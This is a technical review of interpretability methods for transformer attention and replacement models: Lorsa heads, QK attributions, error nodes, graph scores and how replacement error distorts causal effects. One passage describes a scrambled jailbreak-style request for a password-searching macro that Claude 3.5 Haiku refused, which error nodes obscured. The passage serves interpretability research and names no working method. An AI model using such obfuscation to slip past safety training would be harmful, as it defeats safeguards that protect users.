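A Lorsa head is like a transcoder feature that can also read from earlier tokens. Its activation at token i is exactly the sum of the terms Aᵢⱼvⱼ, one for each source token j, and there is only one attention pattern to explain.

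| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Ideally, every Lorsa head would have its own simple query-key circuit. He and colleagues tried this, but the error rose sharply when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. So they kept the full dimension and saved parameters by having 64 Lorsa heads share one set of query and key matrices in Pythia-160M, and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Heads in a group attend to the same positions but differ in what they copy. They acknowledge that this sharing casts some doubt on whether the heads are independently interpretable.

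He and colleagues also tested whether Lorsa could reuse the original's query and key matrices. It left 12.4% of the variance unexplained with those matrices fixed, 11.2% when training could adjust them, and 11.3% when training started from random matrices. They conclude that Lorsa learns something that the original matrices don't contain. The surrogate fits best when its attention patterns can differ from the original's, which reduces the replacement error but makes it harder to tell where the original attends.

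Lorsa heads are often readable. In automated tests on Pythia-160M, they scored higher than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and tied in 15. In Llama-3.1-8B, on the prompt "36+62=", three heads retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

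To find heads like these, He and colleagues used path patching. They removed a Lorsa head's output and let the change reach the model's prediction only through residual connections and MLPs, not through other attention heads. This measures how much the head's output matters. It doesn't test whether the original block would respond the same way to a perturbed input, as a paired experiment would.

Lorsa also has trouble with the kind of mechanism behind "Aunt Sally", where a head in one layer determines where a head in a later layer attends. He and colleagues found Lorsa heads that do the copying step of induction, including one specific to the word "you", but their early attempts to find pairs of Lorsa heads that work together through queries and keys failed. The 2026 conference version of their paper describes an early attempt to make an entire toy transformer sparse, which revealed clean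 circuits that hold across prompts. It is unclear whether this would work in a large model.

### Explaining a score by pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues left the attention blocks alone and set out to explain the scores that the original heads compute. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is

xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose an SAE on the residual stream writes xᵢ as Σ aₘpₘ plus an offset and an error, and xⱼ as Σ bₙpₙ plus an offset and an error. Here aₘ and bₙ are the activations of features at the two positions, and the p's are their write directions. When we multiply this out, the score becomes

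Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (pₘᵀ M pₙ) + terms with an offset or an error

Each product in the double sum pairs one feature on the query side, where the head attends from, with one on the key side, where it attends to. A large positive product means the pair makes the head attend more to position j. Kamath and colleagues call these products QK attributions. They and the remaining terms add up exactly to the score, so this decomposition has no replacement error, although some of the sum may come from error terms that nobody can interpret.

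This shows why a head attended to a token, but not which heads matter for a given edge of the graph. If two transcoder features are several layers apart, information can travel between them through many chains of heads. With 12 heads and a residual connection at each layer, five layers offer 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, not counting the different tokens a route could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAE features from the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through at most one attention block. They then calculated each head's share of the edge. However, this method puts the original MLPs back in the path, so the influences that pass through them are no longer linear.

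The researchers returned to both failures in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried the edge from "Sally" to "say Sally". The scores of these heads suggested that they attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where the selected heads computed their scores, so what those heads would copy from "Sally" stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

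This experiment ran in the original model with its attention patterns free to change, so it tests what frozen patterns leave out. The result is also messier than the textbook account of induction, in which the head looks for the token that followed the last "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues didn't examine the role of position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context involves choosing between options. They weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and strengthened them on A or C, and report that the results supported this mechanism. How the model identifies the correct answer remains largely unexplained. The "correct answer" features appear to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from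 other tokens.

Another example shows how much of a computation can happen in the attention scores. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana". The heads that carried this input differed more clearly. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. When the researchers added a "red" feature and subtracted a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An ordinary attribution graph would not have shown this difference, because each edge adds all the heads together.

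QK attributions explain attention scores but not the attention pattern. The softmax normalizes scores across tokens, so a token can gain weight just because another token's score has fallen. All the relevant numbers are available, including negative ones, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important cases of suppression.

### Too many pairs, and too many heads

Attribution by pairs also produces many numbers. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens, and with 200 features it has 40,000. A prompt of 20 tokens contains 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself, so a model with 144 heads and 100 active features per position has about 300 million products. With frozen patterns, tracing the inputs to one feature takes only one number for each earlier feature.

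Researchers can shorten the list by adding up the products that involve each feature, which leaves 200 totals instead of 10,000 entries. But positive and negative contributions can cancel in a total. If a query-side "first name" feature contributes +5 when paired with one key-side feature and −5 when paired with another, its total is 0, even though the feature may strongly affect the score.

Another option is to use the head's own matrices. In a Pythia-160M head, queries and keys have 64 dimensions, so a standard factorisation of M gives at most 64 products for each score, however many features are active. But these directions may not mean anything to a person. In related work, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional features that model components write into tokens and attention heads then read. *Sparse Attention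 Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of a known GPT-2 circuit and found details of its redundant paths that earlier studies had missed.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) keeps the feature pairs but turns them into rules, which makes each pair easier to read. A rule might be that feature a at an earlier position, followed by feature b at the current one, makes some output feature more or less likely.

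A single attention function can also be spread across several heads. He et al. estimated how many original heads contribute to each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M by counting the heads needed to account for 90% of its output. One was enough for about half of the Lorsa heads, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. For instance, two heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to the "you" head. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, which doesn't match this breakdown.

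Someone who studies a single original head may therefore see only part of a mechanism, mixed with parts of others that share the same query and key matrices. The feature pair that contributes most to the head's attention score could belong to one of those other mechanisms. Lorsa combines the parts of a mechanism that are spread across heads in one layer, but not across several layers.

Freezing attention also makes interventions harder to interpret. To stop Haiku from saying "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to the right token, heads in later layers compensate by attending to it instead. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads. An experimenter who freezes the rest of the model is therefore likely to overestimate how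 much the model depends on any small group of heads.

### Replacing attention and MLPs together

With surrogates for both attention and MLP sublayers, researchers can replace every sublayer in the model. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that includes He, combines Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a public tool that draws their graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. Lorsa heads appear as nodes alongside the transcoder features, and users can look up which query-side and key-side features contributed most to each head's attention, both as pairs and as totals. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates these surrogates' release to April 2026.

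For "Aunt Sally", such a graph could in principle show both the copying of "Sally" and the features that directed attention to it. But those features would explain why a Lorsa head attended to "Sally", and Lorsa's attention patterns can differ from the original model's. Replacing attention also adds a source of error that freezing avoids. Kamath and colleagues tried another surrogate for attention, the multi-token transcoder, whose features move between positions along combinations of the original heads' patterns. Its errors built up across layers, as they did with attention-output SAEs, so they chose residual-stream SAEs instead. Neuronpedia's description of the complete models includes no replacement error, output gap or interventions on the original, so users can't tell from it how serious the problem is in those models.

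Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of using surrogates for individual sublayers. An image can have hundreds of tokens, which would make a graph of token-to-token influences enormous, so they averaged each feature over all tokens. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly features in one layer affect those in the next. Each edge in the resulting graph combines the effects of attention and the MLP between those layers.

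They also tested these links by ablating a circuit's features at one layer of a standard vision transformer. The activations of the circuit's later features fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen circuits. Features in a circuit therefore influence one another more than those in a random circuit do, although the effect in random circuits is also sizeable. Because the method averages over tokens, it can't show which part of the image a head attended to.

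## What do error terms repair, and what do they hide?

A replacement model that runs on its own often chooses a different token from the original, and tracing its computation then does little to explain the original's choice. To explain a particular output, researchers therefore add back each surrogate's error on that prompt. The outputs then match exactly, but these error terms are vectors that nobody can interpret.

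### Building a local replacement model

The corrected copy is the local replacement model. Researchers build it for one prompt at a time.

1. They run the original model on the prompt. At every token and layer, they record the MLP's input and output, the attention patterns and the numbers that normalisation divides by.
2. They run the surrogates on the recorded inputs and subtract their outputs from the MLPs' outputs. This gives one error vector e for each token and each replaced layer.
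3. They put the surrogates in place of the MLPs and add the matching error vector to each output as a constant.
4. They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

For a prompt of 20 tokens, the 18-layer model needs 340 error vectors, one for each token at each of its 17 MLPs.

The copy now reproduces the original's run exactly. Both models start from the same token vectors. If the residual stream entering a layer is the same in both, the stored attention pattern is the one the original would compute, so the attention block's output is the same too. The surrogate then receives the original MLP's input x, and its corrected output is

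g(x) + e = g(x) + f(x) − g(x) = f(x)

The stream leaving the layer is therefore also the same. The same argument applies to each later layer, so every residual stream vector and every logit matches.

This argument works for any g, even a surrogate that always outputs zero. The error vector is then the MLP's entire output, and the local replacement model still matches the original's predictions exactly, although the surrogate explains nothing. The match comes from the subtraction in step 2, so it isn't evidence that the features do what the MLP does.

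The match also holds only on the prompt that supplied the errors, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out. Suppose an MLP computes f(x) = x², its surrogate computes g(x) = 2x, and the prompt gives x = 3. The MLP outputs 9 and the surrogate outputs 6, so the stored error is 3. If an intervention raises x to 4, the MLP outputs 16 but the corrected surrogate outputs 2(4) + 3 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, whereas here the slope is 2 in the surrogate and 6 in the MLP.

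### From the corrected copy to a graph

Once attention patterns and normalization denominators are fixed, the only nonlinear steps left in the corrected copy are the features' activation functions, so researchers can draw an attribution graph of it. The graph has nodes for input tokens, active features and possible next tokens, plus an error node for each error vector.

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

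A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths from the source's write direction to the target's read direction. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the attention weight and the head's matrix W.

In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, the "Sally" feature had an activation of 2 and contributed 0.8 to "say Sally" through one head. If a second head put a weight of 0.5 on "Sally" and had a dot product of 0.2, it would add 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, bringing the edge weight to 1.0. For a CLT, the sum also covers every layer that the source feature writes to before the target reads.

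The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, which is the input to its activation function. The sum is exact for a preactivation, and it remains informative when the preactivation is negative and so the feature is off. Mazur and colleagues also have edges add up to preactivations in their work on an image generator.

Finding all the edges into one node takes one backward pass through the model, so the compute needed for a full graph grows with the number of active features. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and work backwards, always expanding the node that currently seems most influential. Mazur and colleagues found it infeasible to run a pass for every feature, because the trace leads back to features at every position in the image.

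Error nodes have only outgoing edges. The weights of these edges follow the same formula, with the error vector in place of the activation and the write direction. In the original network, the error f(x) − g(x) depends on x, and therefore on everything earlier in the network that shaped x. The copy holds the error constant, so nothing earlier in the copy can affect it.

Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature raises the logit for "basketball" partly through a computation that the surrogate at layer 8 failed to learn. The error term keeps the prediction right, but the graph shows that part of the influence starting at an error node in layer 8, with no connection back to the "Michael Jordan" feature.

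### An earlier kind of error node

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had already used error nodes in circuits made of SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, and treated the features and the errors as parts of the model's computation. They considered the errors, which made up 1 to 15% of the variance, too large to leave out.

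Marks and colleagues kept the original MLPs and attention blocks running instead of replacing them, so an error could change when something earlier in the model changed. Their error nodes could therefore have incoming edges, unlike those in an attribution graph.

They tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement, using prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should choose a singular verb. They measured how much of the model's performance a circuit accounts for by setting every node outside the circuit to that node's average value. A circuit of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half.

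They then removed the error nodes from the circuits as well. Removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged performance, while removing the MLP and attention errors did less harm. A likely reason is that a residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything that earlier sublayers wrote, whereas an SAE on an MLP's output reconstructs only that MLP's contribution. This is mildly encouraging for attribution graphs that replace only MLPs, but Pythia-70M is a very small model, and the errors came from SAEs rather than transcoders.

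Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes generally accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs. They suggested that this share could measure SAE quality.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues developed two scores for attribution graphs. To compute either score, they first take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide the weights of the edges into each node by their total so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. A node's influence on a logit is the total strength of all the paths from the node to that logit.

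*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of path strength that runs from tokens to logits without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the logits.

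Suppose a logit gets 0.8 of its input from feature A and 0.2 from an error node. Feature A gets 0.7 of its input from tokens and 0.3 from another error node. The only path from the tokens to the logit goes through A, so

replacement = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

For completeness, the logit has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0.8, its influence on the logit:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.76

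Completeness is higher because it counts partial explanations. We know the source of 80% of the logit's input, even though we can't trace all of it back to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues publish both scores for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each set of surrogates has 10 million features.

| Surrogates | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
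| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the large gap in the replacement scores may mostly reflect path length. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are, but a path with n edges keeps only 0.8ⁿ of its strength. In another pair of graphs, for an analogy about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives about 0.60 for the CLT (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders (0.78^3.7). Both are close to the published replacement scores, but this check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

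If path length does explain the gap, a CLT scores well partly because it skips steps, which is an improvement only if the original model skips them too. If the original model doesn't skip them, surrogates that follow every step will tend to get a lower replacement score than a CLT that collapses them, as it did with the Copenhagen features.

Taking absolute values can also make a graph look more complete than it is. For example, a feature might receive +10 from one feature, −10 from another and +1 from an error node. Measured by absolute value, only 1/21 of its input, or about 5%, is error. But the two large inputs cancel, so the feature's entire net input comes from the error node.

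The surrogate with the smaller reconstruction error does not always score better. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* uses graphs from 300 conversations to study features that describe a whole turn rather than a single token. An SAE trained with both kinds of feature had a slightly higher per-token error than an ordinary SAE (0.167 against 0.162), but it scored better than ordinary features that the researchers had combined over each turn afterwards.

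### How much of the graph people see

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence on the logits and keep the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. They then prune the remaining edges similarly, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* first limits the graph to 4,096 features, then uses thresholds of 80% and 95%. None of these numbers has a principled basis. Ameisen and colleagues describe theirs as arbitrary, chosen by hand so that the graphs keep the important paths but stay small enough to read.

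Pruned nodes count as errors in the scores. The table shows the trade-off for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. A reader can take in 27 nodes fairly quickly, but at that size more than 40% of the weighted input comes from error nodes or from nodes that are no longer in the graph.

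A low score for a pruned graph can therefore mean that the surrogates failed or that pruning removed many working features. The ambiguity is greater for smaller graphs built by hand or by software. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that Neuronpedia's versions of the two scores give credit only to features in a group in the reduced graph. A score of 0.6 on such a graph isn't comparable with 0.6 on a full one.

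Published diagrams are usually even simpler. Ameisen and colleagues merge related features into boxes and show only the parts they find most noteworthy. They don't calculate scores for these diagrams, because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognise a maths problem. This is a reasonable way to present a finding, but readers can't tell from the diagram how much of the computation it covers.

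### A request that the surrogates could not read

In one case, error nodes hid the part of the computation that mattered most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, for an office macro that would search for passwords, and the model refused. In the graph, features related to refusal were active where the assistant's reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

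Ameisen and colleagues didn't find this surprising. The text is very unlike the CLT's training data, so the CLT probably approximates the MLPs badly on it. The local replacement model still refuses because its outputs match the original's by construction. The error vectors supply whatever the features miss, which on this prompt is most of what the MLPs computed from the scrambled words. This is a problem for using attribution graphs to study jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), since such prompts are often deliberately unusual.

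### What the errors contain

Ameisen and colleagues think error nodes arise partly because their surrogates have too few features to cover every concept the model represents. Research on SAEs suggests there are other causes too, so larger surrogates may not remove the errors entirely.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the SAE's error on x, then tested it on held-out activations. The map explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, whereas it would have explained none if the errors were random noise. A linear probe predicted the error's squared length even better, explaining 70 to 95% of its variance for most SAEs.

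This splits the error into a part that is linear in x and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, when SAEs had more features but the same number active per token, the linear part shrank and the remainder stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues infer that the features an SAE hasn't learned yet are mostly in the linear part.

They also trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part, and the features from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences favor the linear part, but they are small and come from a single SAE's error.

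The nonlinear part of the error may not represent anything in the model. The journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that the SAE itself adds "introduced error". If so, an error node could mix concepts that the surrogate missed with artefacts of the surrogate, and nothing in the graph separates the two. Omitting the nonlinear part still harms the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added back one part of the error at a time, each reduced the damage roughly in proportion to its size.

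They also found that large SAEs mostly made their biggest errors on the same tokens as small ones, which is discouraging for difficult prompts. If surrogates for MLPs behave the same way, training larger ones would reduce the errors overall but leave them concentrated on the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues also discuss whether SAE errors are unusually harmful, citing a result that replacing an activation with its reconstruction increases the loss more than a random change of the same size does. Later work found that the gap disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activations. Models seem to be more sensitive to changes in such directions than to arbitrary noise, so adding random noise of the same size probably underestimates the harm from a replacement error.

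All these results concern SAEs, and a transcoder's error could be different, because a transcoder has to predict a computation rather than copy a vector. But Paulo and Belrose improved their transcoder by adding a term that is linear in the input, which is indirect evidence that part of an ordinary transcoder's error is linear, as it is for SAEs.

If so, some of what error nodes hide might be recoverable. Engels and colleagues found that the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network could predict up to about 10% of a later SAE's total error. In principle, researchers could use such predictions to give error nodes some incoming edges, though most of the error would still not be traced to earlier parts of the network.

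### What the scores cannot detect

A graph can also leave out a cause without an error node to mark the gap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, which is part of why the model answers. But a feature with zero activation has no outgoing edges, so the graph doesn't include it, and neither score goes down.

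Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Once researchers suspect that an inactive feature matters, they can add it to the graph and trace what suppressed it, but it is hard to know which of the millions of inactive features to add.

The more basic limitation is that researchers compute both scores entirely within the local replacement model. The graph's edges come from the surrogates' weights and a single recorded run of the original model. No one changes anything in the original model to see how it responds. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength, and for the strongest they require intervening on the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. By that standard, even a very high score does not show that the original model uses any of the features in the graph.

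Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare surrogates and to flag prompts that the method handles badly, not as targets to maximise for their own sake. They rely on perturbation experiments for evidence about mechanisms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* likewise uses interventions to check the edge weights, and it reports the two scores separately.

A surrogate can get perfect scores while computing the wrong function. Suppose again that the MLP computes f(x) = x², but the surrogate now computes g(x) = 3x. On the prompt where x = 3, both output 9, so the error is zero. If every surrogate in the model has zero error on this prompt, no error node has any influence, and both scores are 1. But at x = 4, the MLP outputs 16 while the surrogate outputs 12.

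## Why can a replacement error distort a measured causal effect?

If the surrogate 3x replaces an MLP that computes x², raising x from 3 to 4 adds 3 to the output instead of 7. The measured effect is off by 4 because the surrogate's error grows from 0 to 4. For any sublayer and any surrogate, the difference between the two effects on the output equals the change in the surrogate's error.

### The change in the error

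Let x be a sublayer's input on the clean run, meaning the run without an intervention, and let x′ be its input after an intervention earlier in the network. Since f = g + e at every input, subtracting the values at x from the values at x′ gives

f(x′) − f(x) = [g(x′) − g(x)] + [e(x′) − e(x)]

The left side is the original sublayer's response to the intervention. The bracket with g is the surrogate's response, and the bracket with e is the part the surrogate misses.

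A local replacement model adds the stored error e(x) to the surrogate's output both with and without the intervention, so its response is

[g(x′) + e(x)] − [g(x) + e(x)] = g(x′) − g(x)

Adding the stored error e(x) to both runs makes the clean output exact, but it also puts e(x) where e(x′) should be on the second run. The error then cancels when the two outputs are subtracted, so the measured effect leaves out e(x′) − e(x). This distortion depends only on how much the error changes between the runs, so it can be zero when the error is large and can be large even when the clean run has no error.

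The size of the error still limits the distortion, which can't be longer than the two errors' lengths added together. If a surrogate's errors were tiny on every input, its effects would be nearly right too, but current surrogates are not that accurate. A normalised error of 11.5% means the error is typically about a third as long as the output's deviation from its average (√0.115 ≈ 0.34). The distortion could then be as long as about two thirds of that deviation, and removing one of 88 active features will often change the output by much less.

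For small interventions we can be more precise. The Jacobian of f, written J_f, is the matrix of its partial derivatives: each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. If x′ = x + δ and δ is small, the original's response is approximately J_f δ and the surrogate's is J_g δ, so

distortion ≈ (J_f − J_g)δ

The training losses for transcoders penalise the size of the error but not its slope. Suppose the input is a single number, f has a slope of 1, and the error is e(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x). The error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Moving x from 0 to 0.001 changes f by 0.001 and the error by about 0.008, so the distortion is about eight times the true effect. If x moves by 1 instead, the true effect is 1 and the distortion is at most 0.02. In general, small errors are most likely to distort measurements of small effects. Real errors probably don't oscillate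 like this, although a JumpReLU threshold does make a surrogate's output jump.

### Three surrogates for one neuron

Suppose an MLP computes f(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 if "Michael" is present and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for "Jordan". The output is 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. If the clean input is (1, 1) and an intervention sets b to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1.

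| Surrogate g | Error at (1, 1) | Error at (1, 0) | Change in error | Effect in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f + 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| ReLU(a) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.6f, with a stored error of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In each row, the last two numbers add up to the true effect. The surrogate f + 0.5 is wrong on every input but gives the right effect. ReLU(a) matches f exactly at (1, 1) and (0, 0), but b has no effect on its output.

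If a and b always appear together in the training data, no reconstruction loss can distinguish ReLU(a) from f. Setting a to 0 lowers both outputs by 1, and so does setting a and b to 0 together, so these interventions can't distinguish them either. A researcher who tried only those two would find perfect agreement and might conclude that "Michael" alone drives the output.

Of the three surrogates, only 0.6f can be corrected with a multiplier. Its responses are always 60% of the true ones, so multiplying them by 5/3 gives the right effect for every intervention on a and b. The surrogate f + 0.5 already gives the right effects, and the third gives an effect of 0 where the true effect is −1, which no multiplier can correct. A trained surrogate's effects may not all be too small by the same fraction, though. The ‖z‖₁ penalty lowers each activation by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a feature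 with an ideal activation of 1 keeps 90% of its effect, while one with an ideal activation of 0.2 keeps only half.

Even f + 0.5 can distort effects on later features. Suppose a later feature computes ReLU(y − 1.2), where y is this MLP's output. In the original, y falls from 1 to 0 and the later feature stays at 0. With f + 0.5 and no correction, y falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the later feature falls from 0.3 to 0, an effect that doesn't exist in the original. Adding the stored error of −0.5 returns y to its correct starting value and removes the false effect. Stored errors help in this way because they give later nonlinear steps the correct starting input.

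### How the gap grows over layers

An intervention usually passes through several layers before it reaches the logits. Let p be the amount by which it has changed the original's residual stream on entry to a layer, and let q be the corresponding change in the local replacement model. The gap between them is d = p − q. If we leave out attention for the moment, each layer adds only an MLP's output to the stream, so to first order

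p_next = p + J_f p

q_next = q + J_g q

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one and writing q as p − d gives

d_next = (I + J_g)d + (J_f − J_g)p

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The term (I + J_g)d is the existing gap, carried forward by the residual connection and the surrogate. The term (J_f − J_g)p is new, and it appears even if both models received exactly the same perturbation.

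As a rough illustration, suppose the stream is a single number, the starting perturbation is 1, and J_f = 0.2 and J_g = 0.1 at every layer.

| Layers passed | Change in the original | Change in the copy | Share of the effect missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 8% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.61 | 35% |
| 10 | 6.19 | 2.59 | 58% |

The surrogates have only half the correct slope, but after one layer the effect is off by 8%, because most of the perturbation travels through the residual connection, which is the same in both models. Close agreement one layer after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate has the right slope. The example exaggerates the error in one way, since all its distortions point in the same direction, while in a real model some of them would cancel.

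If the original's attention patterns are frozen too, attention multiplies p and q by the same matrix, so it adds no new gap between them. It can still amplify the existing gap and copy it to later token positions.

The derivation relies on the stored errors to ensure that both Jacobians are evaluated at the same clean input. Without them, the surrogates' inputs differ from the original's even before an intervention, so J_g is evaluated at a different point. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also needs a longer sum, because its output at one layer depends on the perturbation at every earlier layer that its features read from.

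### Other sources of distortion

The identity accounts only for the surrogate's own error. Effects measured in a local replacement model can also be wrong because of what researchers freeze, or because the intervention activates parts of the network that were inactive on the clean run.

Frozen attention is one such cause. If an intervention changes a head's attention weight from A to A′ and the value it copies from v to v′, the head's contribution changes by

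A′v′ − Av = A(v′ − v) + (A′ − A)v′

The frozen copy keeps only A(v′ − v). In the "Aunt Sally" arithmetic, removing the "name of an aunt" feature lowered the input to "say Sally" by 0.3 in the original, entirely through the term the copy leaves out.

Frozen normalisation mainly affects the size of an effect. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and normalisation divides it by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the stream leaves the original's normalised vector unchanged, but a copy that still divides by 5 produces (1.2, 1.6). If an intervention instead adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream, the original divides by the new length, about 7.1, so its output is only 71% as large as the copy's. Strong steering can therefore have a larger effect in the copy than in the original. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing denominators explain why the sizes of effects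 in their two models differed so much, even where the directions were similar.

Features that are off on the clean run can also distort the estimated effect. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +2 from the form of the question and −3 from "Michael Jordan" features. Its preactivation is −1, so it is off. If an intervention removes the "Michael Jordan" features, the preactivation rises to 2 and the feature turns on. An estimate based on the attribution graph misses this effect because the graph leaves out inactive features. Rerunning the local replacement model can catch it, because the surrogates recompute their activations, so the two methods can give different results for the same intervention. Ameisen and colleagues suggest running ablations to find inactive features that are "one ablation away" from turning on.

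The original model may also compensate for an intervention in a way that the surrogate doesn't. Suppose a signal s is always 1 in the training data, and a later MLP writes ReLU(1 − s) as a backup. The backup is always 0 on that data, so a surrogate that always outputs 0 has no error there. If an intervention sets s to 0, the original MLP writes 1, so the effect on the sum of signal and backup is 0. With the surrogate, the measured effect is −1. Ameisen and colleagues mention self-correction by initially inactive components as a reason an intervention might have less effect than their graphs predict.

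The backup example is one case of a wider problem. Interventions can give the surrogate inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives some indirect evidence that this matters. The study simplified models in several ways, such as keeping only the main directions in their queries and keys, and found that the simplified versions were less faithful to the originals on unfamiliar data, including programming languages new to the models. The evidence is indirect because the tests changed the inputs instead of intervening inside the network, and the simplified models were not transcoders. But interventions can take a network even further from familiar data. To change Claude's output noticeably, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, values that never occur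 in an ordinary run because activations can't be negative.

A CLT may also carry out steps in a different order from the original. In the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" example, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. The CLT's collapsed graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original works as the per-layer transcoders suggest, suppressing "Denmark" halfway through the network would weaken the later Copenhagen features. In the CLT, the layer-1 features' outputs to later layers are already fixed by then, so the suppression would not change them.

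### Where researchers measure the effect

How much all this matters depends on which network researchers run after the intervention.

| Where they measure the effect | What responds | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected replacement model | Surrogates and freshly computed attention | Wrong starting values and wrong slopes |
| Local replacement model | Surrogates only | Wrong slopes, plus frozen errors, attention and normalisation |
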